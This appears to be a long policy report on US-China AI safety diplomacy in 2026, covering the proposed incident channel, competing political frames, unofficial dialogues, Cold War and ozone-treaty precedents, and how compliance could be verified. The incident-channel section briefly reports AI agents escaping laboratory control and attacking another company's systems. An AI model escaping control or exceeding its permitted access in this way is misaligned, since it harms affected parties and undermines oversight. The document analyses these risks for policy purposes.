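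The disagreement is mostly about courtesy, but it could cause practical trouble. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, but the White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI. An official who read the American text in the technical sense might conclude that an "SI incident" must involve a system that doesn't exist yet. The Chinese wording is safer because it clearly covers the hacking agents of 2026.

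The governments differ more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A month later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed almost exactly what Kratsios had ruled out when he said that the two countries should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

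The two governments also describe their overall relationship differently. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit called for a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese text in September added "respect" before those words. Wang said that respect includes accepting each country's choice of social system and its "core interests", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In Chinese diplomacy, core interests include Taiwan, and Beijing also regards chip controls as an attack on its right to develop. A Chinese official can therefore argue that the agreed basis for the relationship already rules out export controls, while an American official can argue that the US never agreed to that.

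### What the incident channel leaves open

Bessent says that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. That is a sensible aim, but it doesn't set out a procedure. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. EconoTimes adds that neither side has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

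The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. At the New York talks, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. Because both companies are American and the damage was small, Washington could reasonably have decided that the attack didn't meet that threshold and not told Beijing. Yet knowing about it would have been very useful to China, because Chinese laboratories run similar tests and could have checked their own isolation.

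A lower threshold could produce too many alerts. California alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents. If governments alerted each other over a direct line to every laboratory's minor escapes, officials might soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

A government also can't warn anyone about an accident it hasn't heard of, and gaps in American reporting rules make it likely that the US government wouldn't hear of one. A national duty to report accidents would make the channel more useful by giving the US government information to share, whether or not China adopted the same duty.

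If agents escaped from an American laboratory into a Chinese power company's computers, and Chinese investigators traced the attack to the United States, they would have to decide whether it was an accident or an act of war. A prompt American warning could help, but a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The warning would therefore have to include details the Chinese could check, such as the addresses of the machines involved and a way to shut the agents down.

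Sharing those details might reveal how the laboratory works, or expose an unknown software flaw that the agents had used and that American spies wanted to keep for themselves. The sender would also be admitting that a leading company had lost control of its technology, and might worry that the receiver would use the admission in propaganda or a trade dispute. Neither public text addresses how the receiver may use what it learns.

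Some designs try to reduce this drawback by keeping the channel narrow. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published in July, would limit it to voluntary exchanges about shared dangers such as malfunctions and criminal misuse, and leave discussion of state-sponsored attacks to other channels. That is probably more realistic than using one channel for everything. But in the power company example, nobody would know at first which kind of incident it was.

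The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about crisis communication, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. Neither government has explained how this would relate to the AI channel. An agreed line is of little use if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War "red telephone", will remain mainly a promise until it has a desk, a procedure and some regular use.

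### Five ways to describe the problem

American and Chinese leaders describe AI safety in several competing ways, and these frames affect which proposals sound reasonable. When AI is described as a race, a warning system sounds like a useful precaution, but a slowdown sounds like a defeat. A slowdown becomes at least worth discussing when AI is described as a danger the two powers share.

| Frame | Who uses it | What it lets onto the agenda | What it tends to keep off |
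|---|---|---|---|
| A race to be won | Trump, many members of Congress | Theft of models, chips, warnings that cost no speed | Any joint slowdown or cap |
| A danger shared by two powers | Xi in Washington, Xiao, some American academics | Testing, loss of control, terrorism, incident warnings | Export controls, spying and other causes of distrust |
| Talks from a position of strength | Bessent, at times Trump | Exchanges that leave the American lead intact | Trading chips for safety promises |
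| Safety as a cover for containing China | Chinese state media and commentators | Export controls, equal treatment | Limits that would freeze the current ranking |
| Every country's right to develop | The Chinese government, many developing countries | Access, training, shared infrastructure, a world body | Restraint at the frontier, deals between two powers |

#### A race to be won

"Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In July 2025, his administration published an AI plan whose title begins with *Winning the Race*. Treating AI as a race is simple and popular, and it helps explain policies such as chip controls and the pursuit of companies that copy American models.

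People who believe in the race can still support safety rules. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opposed a pause because "we have adversaries that are moving ahead", but he wanted safeguards. In 2025 he and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in government testing. House Speaker Mike Johnson had much the same worry in 2026 but concluded that companies could regulate themselves. People who accept the race frame reject a slowdown that only one side observes, but they disagree about how much other regulation counts as a slowdown.

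Framing AI development as a race is a poor way to understand dangers that don't depend on who is ahead, such as the leading country losing control of a system it built.

#### A danger shared by two powers

At the opening of the Washington summit, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News. In this framing, an escaped AI system or a terrorist with a biological weapon is a common enemy. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy expert at Cornell University, told ABC that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which made forceful joint action very difficult.

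The frame is strongest where harm would reach both countries whoever caused it. But it can make agreement sound easier than it is, because both governments can want to avoid a catastrophe while disagreeing about how likely one is and who should bear the burden of preventing it. Xi's promise also requires little of him for now, since Chinese regulators still set no pass mark for loss of control when they assess a chatbot.

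"Human control" can mean several things. For nuclear weapons, it means a person decides whether to use them. For a frontier model, it could mean that researchers can reliably shut it down, or that an official approves its important actions. For the Chinese Communist Party, it may also include control over what the model says. Bessent's language about keeping human judgment in command is close enough to Xi's that the two governments could start from it, but they would need to say which of these meanings they intend.

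#### Talks from a position of strength

On this view, the United States can safely talk because it leads, and it should talk only in ways that preserve its lead. Trump came close to this view in September, when he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent has long put staying ahead first, but in November he spoke more even-handedly of two nations reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

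This framing makes the talks easier to defend in Washington, since nobody can call them a concession to a stronger rival. It also limits what the talks can achieve, because China has little reason to accept an arrangement meant to keep it in second place, and because the American lead of roughly half a year may not last.

By contrast, Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both the American and Chinese accounts let audiences at home believe that the other side entered the talks out of weakness. They can't both be right, but each may help its own government justify taking part.

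#### Safety as a cover for containing China

The same Chinese commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks, and thought this would only push Chinese companies to become more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times. Experts interviewed by the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, have long described American technology controls as containment, an effort to stop China from rising.

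This helps to explain why the foreign ministry called the September proposals for a slowdown "fearmongering". To Beijing, the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown that would preserve their lead, and Amodei also wanted to keep chip controls. Later that month, Xi spoke in Washington about human control. Beijing seems willing to discuss the dangers but not to accept America's view of how to address them.

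The suspicion has some basis, since American officials openly say that export controls are meant to keep China behind. But that doesn't mean the dangers are invented. Chinese scientists have warned about some of the same risks, and Shanghai AI Lab tests for them. The suspicion becomes an obstacle when it leads officials to treat every proposed limit as a trick, even those that would restrict American companies more than Chinese ones.

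#### Every country's right to develop

In its official statements to other countries, China says AI governance should spread the technology's benefits. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. China's UN resolution on capacity-building uses the same language.

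China has promoted this idea through the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the APEC summit that autumn. China said the organization should help countries coordinate their development plans, rules and technical standards, and close the gap between those that have AI and those that don't. A year later in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Asia Times reports 28 partners, mainly from the Global South, which is consistent with 29 signatories if China is the other one.

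The organization gives Beijing a forum that it leads and where nobody will ask it to justify its chip imports or its lag behind American laboratories. The organization could still help, for example by training regulators in countries that have none. But it has no obvious role in restraining frontier models, and Washington is unlikely to join. If it starts writing technical standards, some American officials will probably take Wang's "globally applicable rules" to mean Chinese rules.

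Some American allies share part of the complaint. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's Mark Carney said his country was working with other democracies so it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the companies that run the largest data centres) on AI. Carney also wants cooperation on safety, but his concern doesn't fit well into any of the American or Chinese frames, because a bargain between Washington and Beijing could make everyone safer and still leave countries like Canada with no say in it.

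#### Where the frames overlap

Speakers switch frames to suit the audience and the proposal. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. But Trump was also discussing safety rules with Xi. He seems to reject rules written jointly by many countries while accepting arrangements he can make with one other president. Xi likewise speaks of shared danger in Washington and development rights elsewhere, and he has urged Chinese companies to become self-reliant in AI, as a leader in a race would.

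The September 2026 agreement contains only measures compatible with all five frames. An exchange of views doesn't slow AI development, narrow the American lead or take anything from developing countries, and it treats the two governments as equals. The same is true of a voluntary warning. A joint slowdown conflicts with the race and containment frames, and relaxing chip controls conflicts with the first and third frames. This explains why the talks started and why they have produced so little beyond an agreement to talk.

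### Whether it is really a race

Some researchers object to the first frame altogether. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, distinguishes three dangers. Race language can create fear and make cooperation harder, even if nobody is racing yet. An actual race can lead developers to neglect safety, and victory could give the winner too much power.

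In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputed the claim that the United States and China are racing to build a superintelligence that would give the winner lasting dominance. He found little evidence that China's government was running such a race. Chinese policy put more weight on spreading AI through industry and public services. He argued that the claim still helps American companies resist regulation, and that it could come true if each government acts as if it were in a race.

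People who think the race is real point out that China's government set a goal in 2017 of becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and that DeepSeek, among others, openly says it wants to build human-level AI. They add that Chinese companies are now only months behind the frontier, and that a state that mainly wants better factories today could later use the same chips and engineers for other purposes. They also argue that because intentions are hard to observe, a government that waits for proof that its rival is racing may get it only after losing its lead.

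The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The United States and China clearly compete in AI for money, military strength and prestige. It is much less certain that one of them could win a lead that lets it dominate the other permanently. Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is strong against people who treat the second claim as obvious because the first is true. But he was writing in 2025, and evidence from that period about Chinese priorities may no longer hold. AI systems have also since taken over a growing share of AI research, which makes a sudden decisive lead easier to imagine.

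How much harm the language does depends on which game the two governments are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, softer speeches wouldn't change anything. But if each government wants to match its rival, its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. In the earlier example with *L* at 600, restraint required at least a 38 percent chance that the rival would hold back too. If a year of boasts about victory lowers a government's estimate of that chance from 50 to 30 percent, it will switch from restraint to racing, even though the technology and the prize are the same.

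Talk of an AI race may also have some value for safety. It can persuade politicians to protect model weights from theft or to pay for testing when an appeal to shared danger would not. Leaders can say one thing to voters and another to a rival, but officials in Beijing read American speeches and can't easily tell which message Trump means.

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. He still expected to compete, but he rejected the usual argument that the race excuses the risks.

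### Unofficial talks

During the gap in official talks, experts from the two countries kept meeting. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track II and official talks Track I. The participants are usually scientists, former officials and scholars. They can't commit their governments to anything, so they can discuss ideas that an official would have to reject.

The best-known series of talks on extreme risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing, the scientists recommended red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, they called AI safety a "global public good". The Shanghai meeting dealt with the danger of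 AI systems deceiving people, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part.

These meetings weaken the claim that worry about AI is an American tactic, because some of China's most respected computer scientists have signed the warnings. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the Washington research institute IAPS, explains that publishing a summary afterwards can be worthwhile because it can create common knowledge. Both sides learn that experts in each country are concerned, and each side knows that the other has learned this. That shared awareness matters when each country wants to match its rival, because a government that privately fears AI may still race if it thinks its rival doesn't know about the fear.

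The same guide recommends keeping secret who said what, and sometimes who attended. That lets participants speak freely, but it makes the talks less convincing to anyone who wasn't there. The discussions also carry a risk, because an expert who explains exactly how a model could do something dangerous may help the other side build such a model.

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao works, has run another long dialogue with the Brookings Institution, on AI and national security. The senior experts who took part produced, among other things, a shared glossary of AI terms. Such basic work is useful because neither government in the official talks has publicly defined "incident", and they can't agree whether to say "AI".

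Track II talks are weakest at influencing governments. The scientists called for red lines in March 2024, and two months later their governments met in Geneva and argued about chip controls. Experts from both countries had been discussing the subject of that November's nuclear promise for years, but American officials had also been pressing China for the promise directly, so it is hard to say how much the unofficial talks contributed. Unofficial talks probably do more to prepare an agreement than to bring one about.

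Such expertise could be more useful inside the official process. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent meetings between technical specialists from both governments. The specialists would not bargain at first, and discussion of red lines would wait until the two sides trust each other more. These meetings would fix one of the reported faults of the Geneva meeting, but it is unclear whether they would fit into trade talks led by a treasury secretary and a vice-premier.

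## What brought rivals into earlier agreements

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 doesn't restrict anyone's AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore compares it with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other and lowered the risk of accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such a measure in June 1963, and within seven weeks signed a treaty that did restrict them. That treaty and a few later ones suggest what other conditions would have to hold before Washington and Beijing accepted a limit on AI.

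### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, important messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Proposals for a direct line had existed since 1954, according to PNND, a network of legislators working on nuclear disarmament, but the two governments built one only because of the crisis. The American position, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was that they should generally keep the line for emergencies moving too fast for normal diplomacy.

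The hotline was easy to accept because neither side had to give up weapons or accept inspectors, and it was useful whoever was ahead. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". An AI incident channel would have a harder task. Leaders in a nuclear crisis usually know they are in one, but each side would have to use an AI channel to report accidents that the other side hasn't noticed.

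A ban on nuclear tests was much harder. The three nuclear powers of the time held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from one American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public alarm spread around the world. In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

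Underground tests held up the treaty for years because instruments couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes. Washington first asked for 20 inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven, and Khrushchev was offering three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a scientist.

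Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspection can therefore hurt the weaker side more, since it may reveal that weakness. Chinese officials might have the same worry about letting Americans count China's AI chips.

The negotiators got around the problem by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The two sides and Britain then finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks. Kennedy still needed Senate approval, and according to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, he won the support of his military chiefs by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

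The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because testing moved underground. It may have delayed a full ban, since the public worried less about tests it couldn't see. Countries did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

France and China refused to join, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still worked because fallout depends on the total number of explosions, and the countries that had done most of the testing had joined. An AI agreement on laboratory accidents could similarly work without a few countries, but one on the misuse of open-weight models probably could not, because that risk depends most on the least careful country.

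The Cuban crisis made both leaders keener on an agreement, but talks stayed stuck on inspections for months afterwards. Earlier crises had made agreement harder. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, which wrecked a planned summit, and an informal pause in testing collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. An AI disaster could bring the US and Chinese governments together, but it could also convince each that the other is dangerous.

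### Parity and satellites in 1972

The Moscow agreements of May 1972 were the first to limit the superpowers' long-range nuclear forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted each country to two missile-defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. An accompanying five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

The reason to limit missile defences was that if one country could shoot down some of the other's missiles, the other would build enough to get through. A ban on large defences left both countries open to destruction, but it removed one motive for building more missiles.

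Whether rivals reached agreement depended heavily on timing. In 1964, when the United States was far ahead, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union turned it down. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based missile launchers to the Americans' 1,054, while the United States led in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads. Each side could see the freeze they agreed to that year as fair, or at least no worse than another decade of building weapons.

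Satellites made it possible to check the limits. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and takes a long time to build, so each country could count the other's from space without asking permission. The agreements forbade both sides to interfere with the satellites or to hide launchers from them. But satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit them. As with underground testing, the competition moved to what the agreement didn't cover, and both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

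It is hard to say how much the 1963 treaty helped bring about later agreements. The Office of the Historian's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963* credits it with setting a precedent for them, including those of 1972. But those came nine years later, and Soviet nuclear parity and better satellites probably explain them better than the treaty does.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, went much further on paper. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

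The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

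Inspections were missing partly because biological weapons work is hard to recognize. A laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons uses much the same equipment as one that makes vaccines, so a visitor might see nothing wrong. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the result in 2001, arguing that it would expose government and company secrets without reliably catching cheats.

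AI software has the same problem to a worrying degree. From the outside, a computer training a medical model looks much like one training a model to attack hospitals. Frontier training runs are easier to detect physically because they need a large data centre and a lot of electricity, both of which Daley notes are visible.

The convention was still useful, because most members seem to have obeyed it and it made biological weapons disgraceful enough that the Soviet government had to hide them. It also didn't leave the United States defenceless, because Washington had already decided it could do without these weapons. If the United States stopped building much more powerful AI in good faith, a secret Chinese programme to build it could do the country far more damage.

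### How the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

Environmental treaties have had to deal more directly with countries that stay outside them. The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which aimed to end the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021).

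The Montreal Protocol limited leakage, the shift of production to countries outside the agreement, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). Members had to limit how much they consumed as well as how much they produced, so they couldn't import what they had stopped making. The protocol also banned trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. The market open to non-members shrank with every country that joined, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

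Poorer countries got more time to reach the same goal, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. India had planned to produce more CFCs and at first resisted. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the money was probably the main reason for both. By 2009 rich countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion (Barrett 2009, *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*). Barrett stresses that the payments also made the trade ban look fair, since a country that joined would be no worse off than before.

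The third ingredient was a supply of substitutes. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. Some of the replacements were not ready in 1987, but *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* finds that the limits caused a large increase in research on alternatives. A modest binding limit may therefore lead to some of the technology that makes a stricter one affordable.

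Barrett warns that ozone was an unusually easy case. The damage threatened every country, mostly through skin cancer, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. Countries also didn't expect better refrigeration technology to give them global dominance.

### Why staying in must beat leaving

Barrett observes in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that no authority can force a country to join a treaty, and that members can withdraw. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the simplest mechanism, in which the remaining members do less after a country leaves, so that country suffers too. This punishment is often too weak on its own because it also hurts the remaining members.

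Barrett (1998) argues that it is harder to stop countries from enjoying a treaty's benefits without joining than to make members keep their promises. But a treaty has to do both, and also get its members to do something they wouldn't have done anyway. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, failed at all three. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, and by 2005 its emissions were about 30 percent above its target. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but each country had to agree to its own next target, so an offender could cancel the penalty by asking for a generous one.

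Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke World Trade Organization rules. The European Union was harmed by these tariffs and had something to gain from punishing the United States for them. It prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President George W. Bush needed to win in 2004. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

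A simplified version of the model in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows how a trade ban can have the same effect. Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty. Joining costs a country 5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten join, each ends up with 20 − 5 = 15. But a country that leaves still gets 18 from the other nine and pays nothing. Every country can work this out, so the treaty collapses.

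Now suppose that trade between any two countries is worth 1 to each of them, and that members refuse to trade with non-members. Counting trade, a country faces these choices:

| Other countries in the treaty | Its payoff if it joins | Its payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 18 | 16 |
| 9 | 24 | 18 |

When the treaty has few members, a country that joins gives up trade with nearly everyone, so joining is worthwhile only once more than six others are in. The treaty can therefore end up with every country in it or none.

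A minimum-participation clause gets countries past the tipping point. If the treaty takes effect only once eight countries have ratified it, signing early is safe because no country has to act before then. Once it takes effect, each of the eight gets 18 by staying and would get 16 by leaving, and the two outsiders have a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption. There is some evidence that tipping occurred. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) shows that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade rules.

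The threat of losing trade has to be big enough to keep countries in. If each trading relationship in the example were worth 0.25 instead of 1, a country would gain by leaving even when all the others were members. The threat also has to be believable. Members of the Montreal Protocol wanted to keep out foreign CFCs anyway, to protect their own efforts, so nobody doubted that they would enforce the ban, and they never had to.

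The main danger of a trade threat is retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg show that a threat is more likely to fail if its targets can answer with tariffs of their own. In their experiment, players could link trade to a shared benefit. Groups tried this more often when any one player could impose the link, but they coordinated less well than when it required a large enough majority. Overall, groups did better when they decided together.

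Barrett and Dannenberg note that trade cooperation is easier than climate cooperation because each country can respond directly to a partner's cheating. An AI agreement between two countries would have the same advantage. The United States and China could agree that it takes effect only if both ratify it, and that if one leaves, the other is free to race. As in the race models described earlier, the threat to race fails if cheating stays hidden for too long.

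Trade pressure would matter more for bringing in other countries or discouraging members from leaving. The United States has already used some of that pressure, because it now withholds many of its best AI chips from China. Threatening to withhold chips from a country that refuses to join works only if members can buy them.

### When one side moved first

Some people hope that a country can start the process by restraining itself. Lifland, for example, wants the United States to pause AI development partly to show Beijing that it is serious. Countries have restrained themselves first in several earlier cases, and in most of them the rival responded, though it is less clear that the first move was the reason.

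The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop nuclear testing if others did. This put Eisenhower under heavy political pressure, and in August he offered a one-year halt. All three nuclear powers ran final tests that autumn and then stopped for nearly three years. The Soviet announcement and the Geneva scientists' report that monitoring could work probably both helped cause the pause. But no treaty required the pause, and the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961.

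Kennedy tried something similar on June 10, 1963, when he promised in a speech at American University that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt", and about three weeks later he accepted the partial ban he had previously rejected. The speech surely improved the mood, but Khrushchev had already agreed to talks in Moscow, the missile crisis had frightened both men, and the argument over inspections had left a partial ban as the only one within reach. Khrushchev also had a growing quarrel with China, and the American negotiator thought he wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. Kennedy's well-timed pause seems to have helped the agreement along rather than caused it.

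In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without asking for anything in return. The United States had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones to deter anyone, while cheap biological weapons might have appealed to poorer enemies. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped that demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed. Nixon's decision probably helped bring about the treaty, but it didn't lead the Soviet Union to restrain its own program, and some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were lying about theirs too.

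In the most successful case, President George H. W. Bush announced on September 27, 1991, that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from land bases abroad, and would destroy the land-based ones. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The speed and similarity of his response suggest that Bush's announcement caused much of it, or at least its timing. But the Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup, and both leaders feared losing track of thousands of small warheads. There were no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised.

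Climate pledges have been less successful. After a 1988 conference, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut their emissions by 20 percent, but Barrett (2008) reports that none did. In 1992, European governments offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did too, and at Kyoto they offered a 15 percent cut on similar terms. Other countries declined both times, so Europe dropped the tax and settled for an 8 percent cut.

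These cases don't rule out an American pause, but they are poor evidence for one. The leaders who acted first to limit weapons gave up things they could easily spare or take back. Kennedy could resume testing the day after a Soviet explosion, Nixon kept his nuclear arsenal, and by 1991 short-range nuclear weapons worried their owners nearly as much as they worried the enemy. But frontier AI is where the American government most wants to stay ahead. A narrower first move, such as reporting every AI escape from a laboratory, would be closer to the precedents.

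### Which of the conditions AI meets

Some conditions turn up repeatedly in earlier agreements between rivals, or are missing where a treaty failed. A handful of cases can't prove that these conditions make agreements possible, especially since people mostly remember the agreements that worked.

| Condition | Evidence | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides fear the same harm | Nuclear war and fallout in 1963, ozone loss in 1987 | Partly. Both governments talk about human control, but no AI accident has frightened them as Cuba did. |
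| Each can check the limit without trusting the other | Satellites in 1972, and the Soviet cheating on biological weapons when nobody could check | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but what happens inside them is not. |
| The limit is narrow enough to get past opponents | Underground tests in 1963, warheads in 1972 | It could, if negotiators accept that work will shift to whatever they leave out. |
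| Neither side expects to win outright | Rough parity in 1972, after the Soviet refusal of 1964 | Doubtful. China is about half a year behind, has fewer chips and may hope to catch up. |
| Staying out costs more than joining | Montreal's trade ban and fund | Not yet. No AI agreement offers its members much or denies outsiders anything. |
| Something can replace what countries give up | New refrigerants, or nuclear weapons in Nixon's case | Mostly not. Safer methods might eventually allow the same progress with less danger. |

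The fourth condition may be the most important. Daley imagines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare and monitor very large training runs but wouldn't cap them. Each would get early warning of what the other was doing. He thinks both might want this if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to warn its rival, even with better monitoring.

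### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Daley uses nuclear history for its methods of checking promises, and calls the analogy to AI "methodological, not strategic". An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating Cold War arms treaties.

AI has enormous civilian value. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has described it as more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. A country that scraps a missile loses only a weapon, but one that limits AI may also lose medical discoveries and economic growth. This is a strong objection to broad limits, but a weaker one to a narrow rule, such as one on models that can design a pathogen, because few legitimate users would miss that ability.

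Private companies build the most advanced AI models, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons and could decide to dismantle them. In this respect the ozone treaty is a better guide than the nuclear treaties, because private companies made CFCs and governments regulated those companies. It helped that the companies could profit from the replacements, which suggests that AI companies would resist regulation less if they could make money from safer systems.

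AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. The 1972 agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, but counting missile silos still made sense at the end. A limit on computing power could be out of date before anyone ratified it, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Montreal may again offer a partial answer. Barrett reports that its members took advice from panels of industry experts and regulators, and adjusted or amended the treaty seven times in its first 11 years. Even that pace would be slow for AI, which might need a technical body that could change the limits within weeks.

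The most difficult difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that software can be copied. It makes sense to count warheads or launchers because every warhead needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Counting models doesn't make sense because anyone with the weights can copy them, and no treaty can recall weights that are already public. Germs also multiply, which makes the Biological Weapons Convention an uncomfortably close precedent. Limits on AI would have to apply earlier, to chips, large training runs and the decision to publish weights.

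Checking those limits raises the same problem Khrushchev had with inspectors. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. He thinks AI makes this worse, because better AI can find more signs of cheating in the same records but can also uncover more of a rival's secrets. Each side would then want to share less, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use the resulting doubt to demand even more intrusive checks.

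## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

How much two rivals have to show each other depends on what they promise. A limit on the size of training runs is easier to check than a promise to slow down research, because large training runs need large buildings full of chips, which are hard to hide. Research is done by perhaps tens of thousands of people and, increasingly, by their AI systems, and that work is much easier to keep secret.

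### What inspectors would have to establish

| Promise | What the other side has to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Where the large groups of chips are, and that none did more than the permitted work | Finding hidden chips |
| Tests before release | That testers had the right model, ran the agreed tests and learned what it can do | Tests can miss dangers |
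| No use for certain purposes | What every running copy of a capable model is doing | One copy needs few chips, and the banned uses are often secret anyway |
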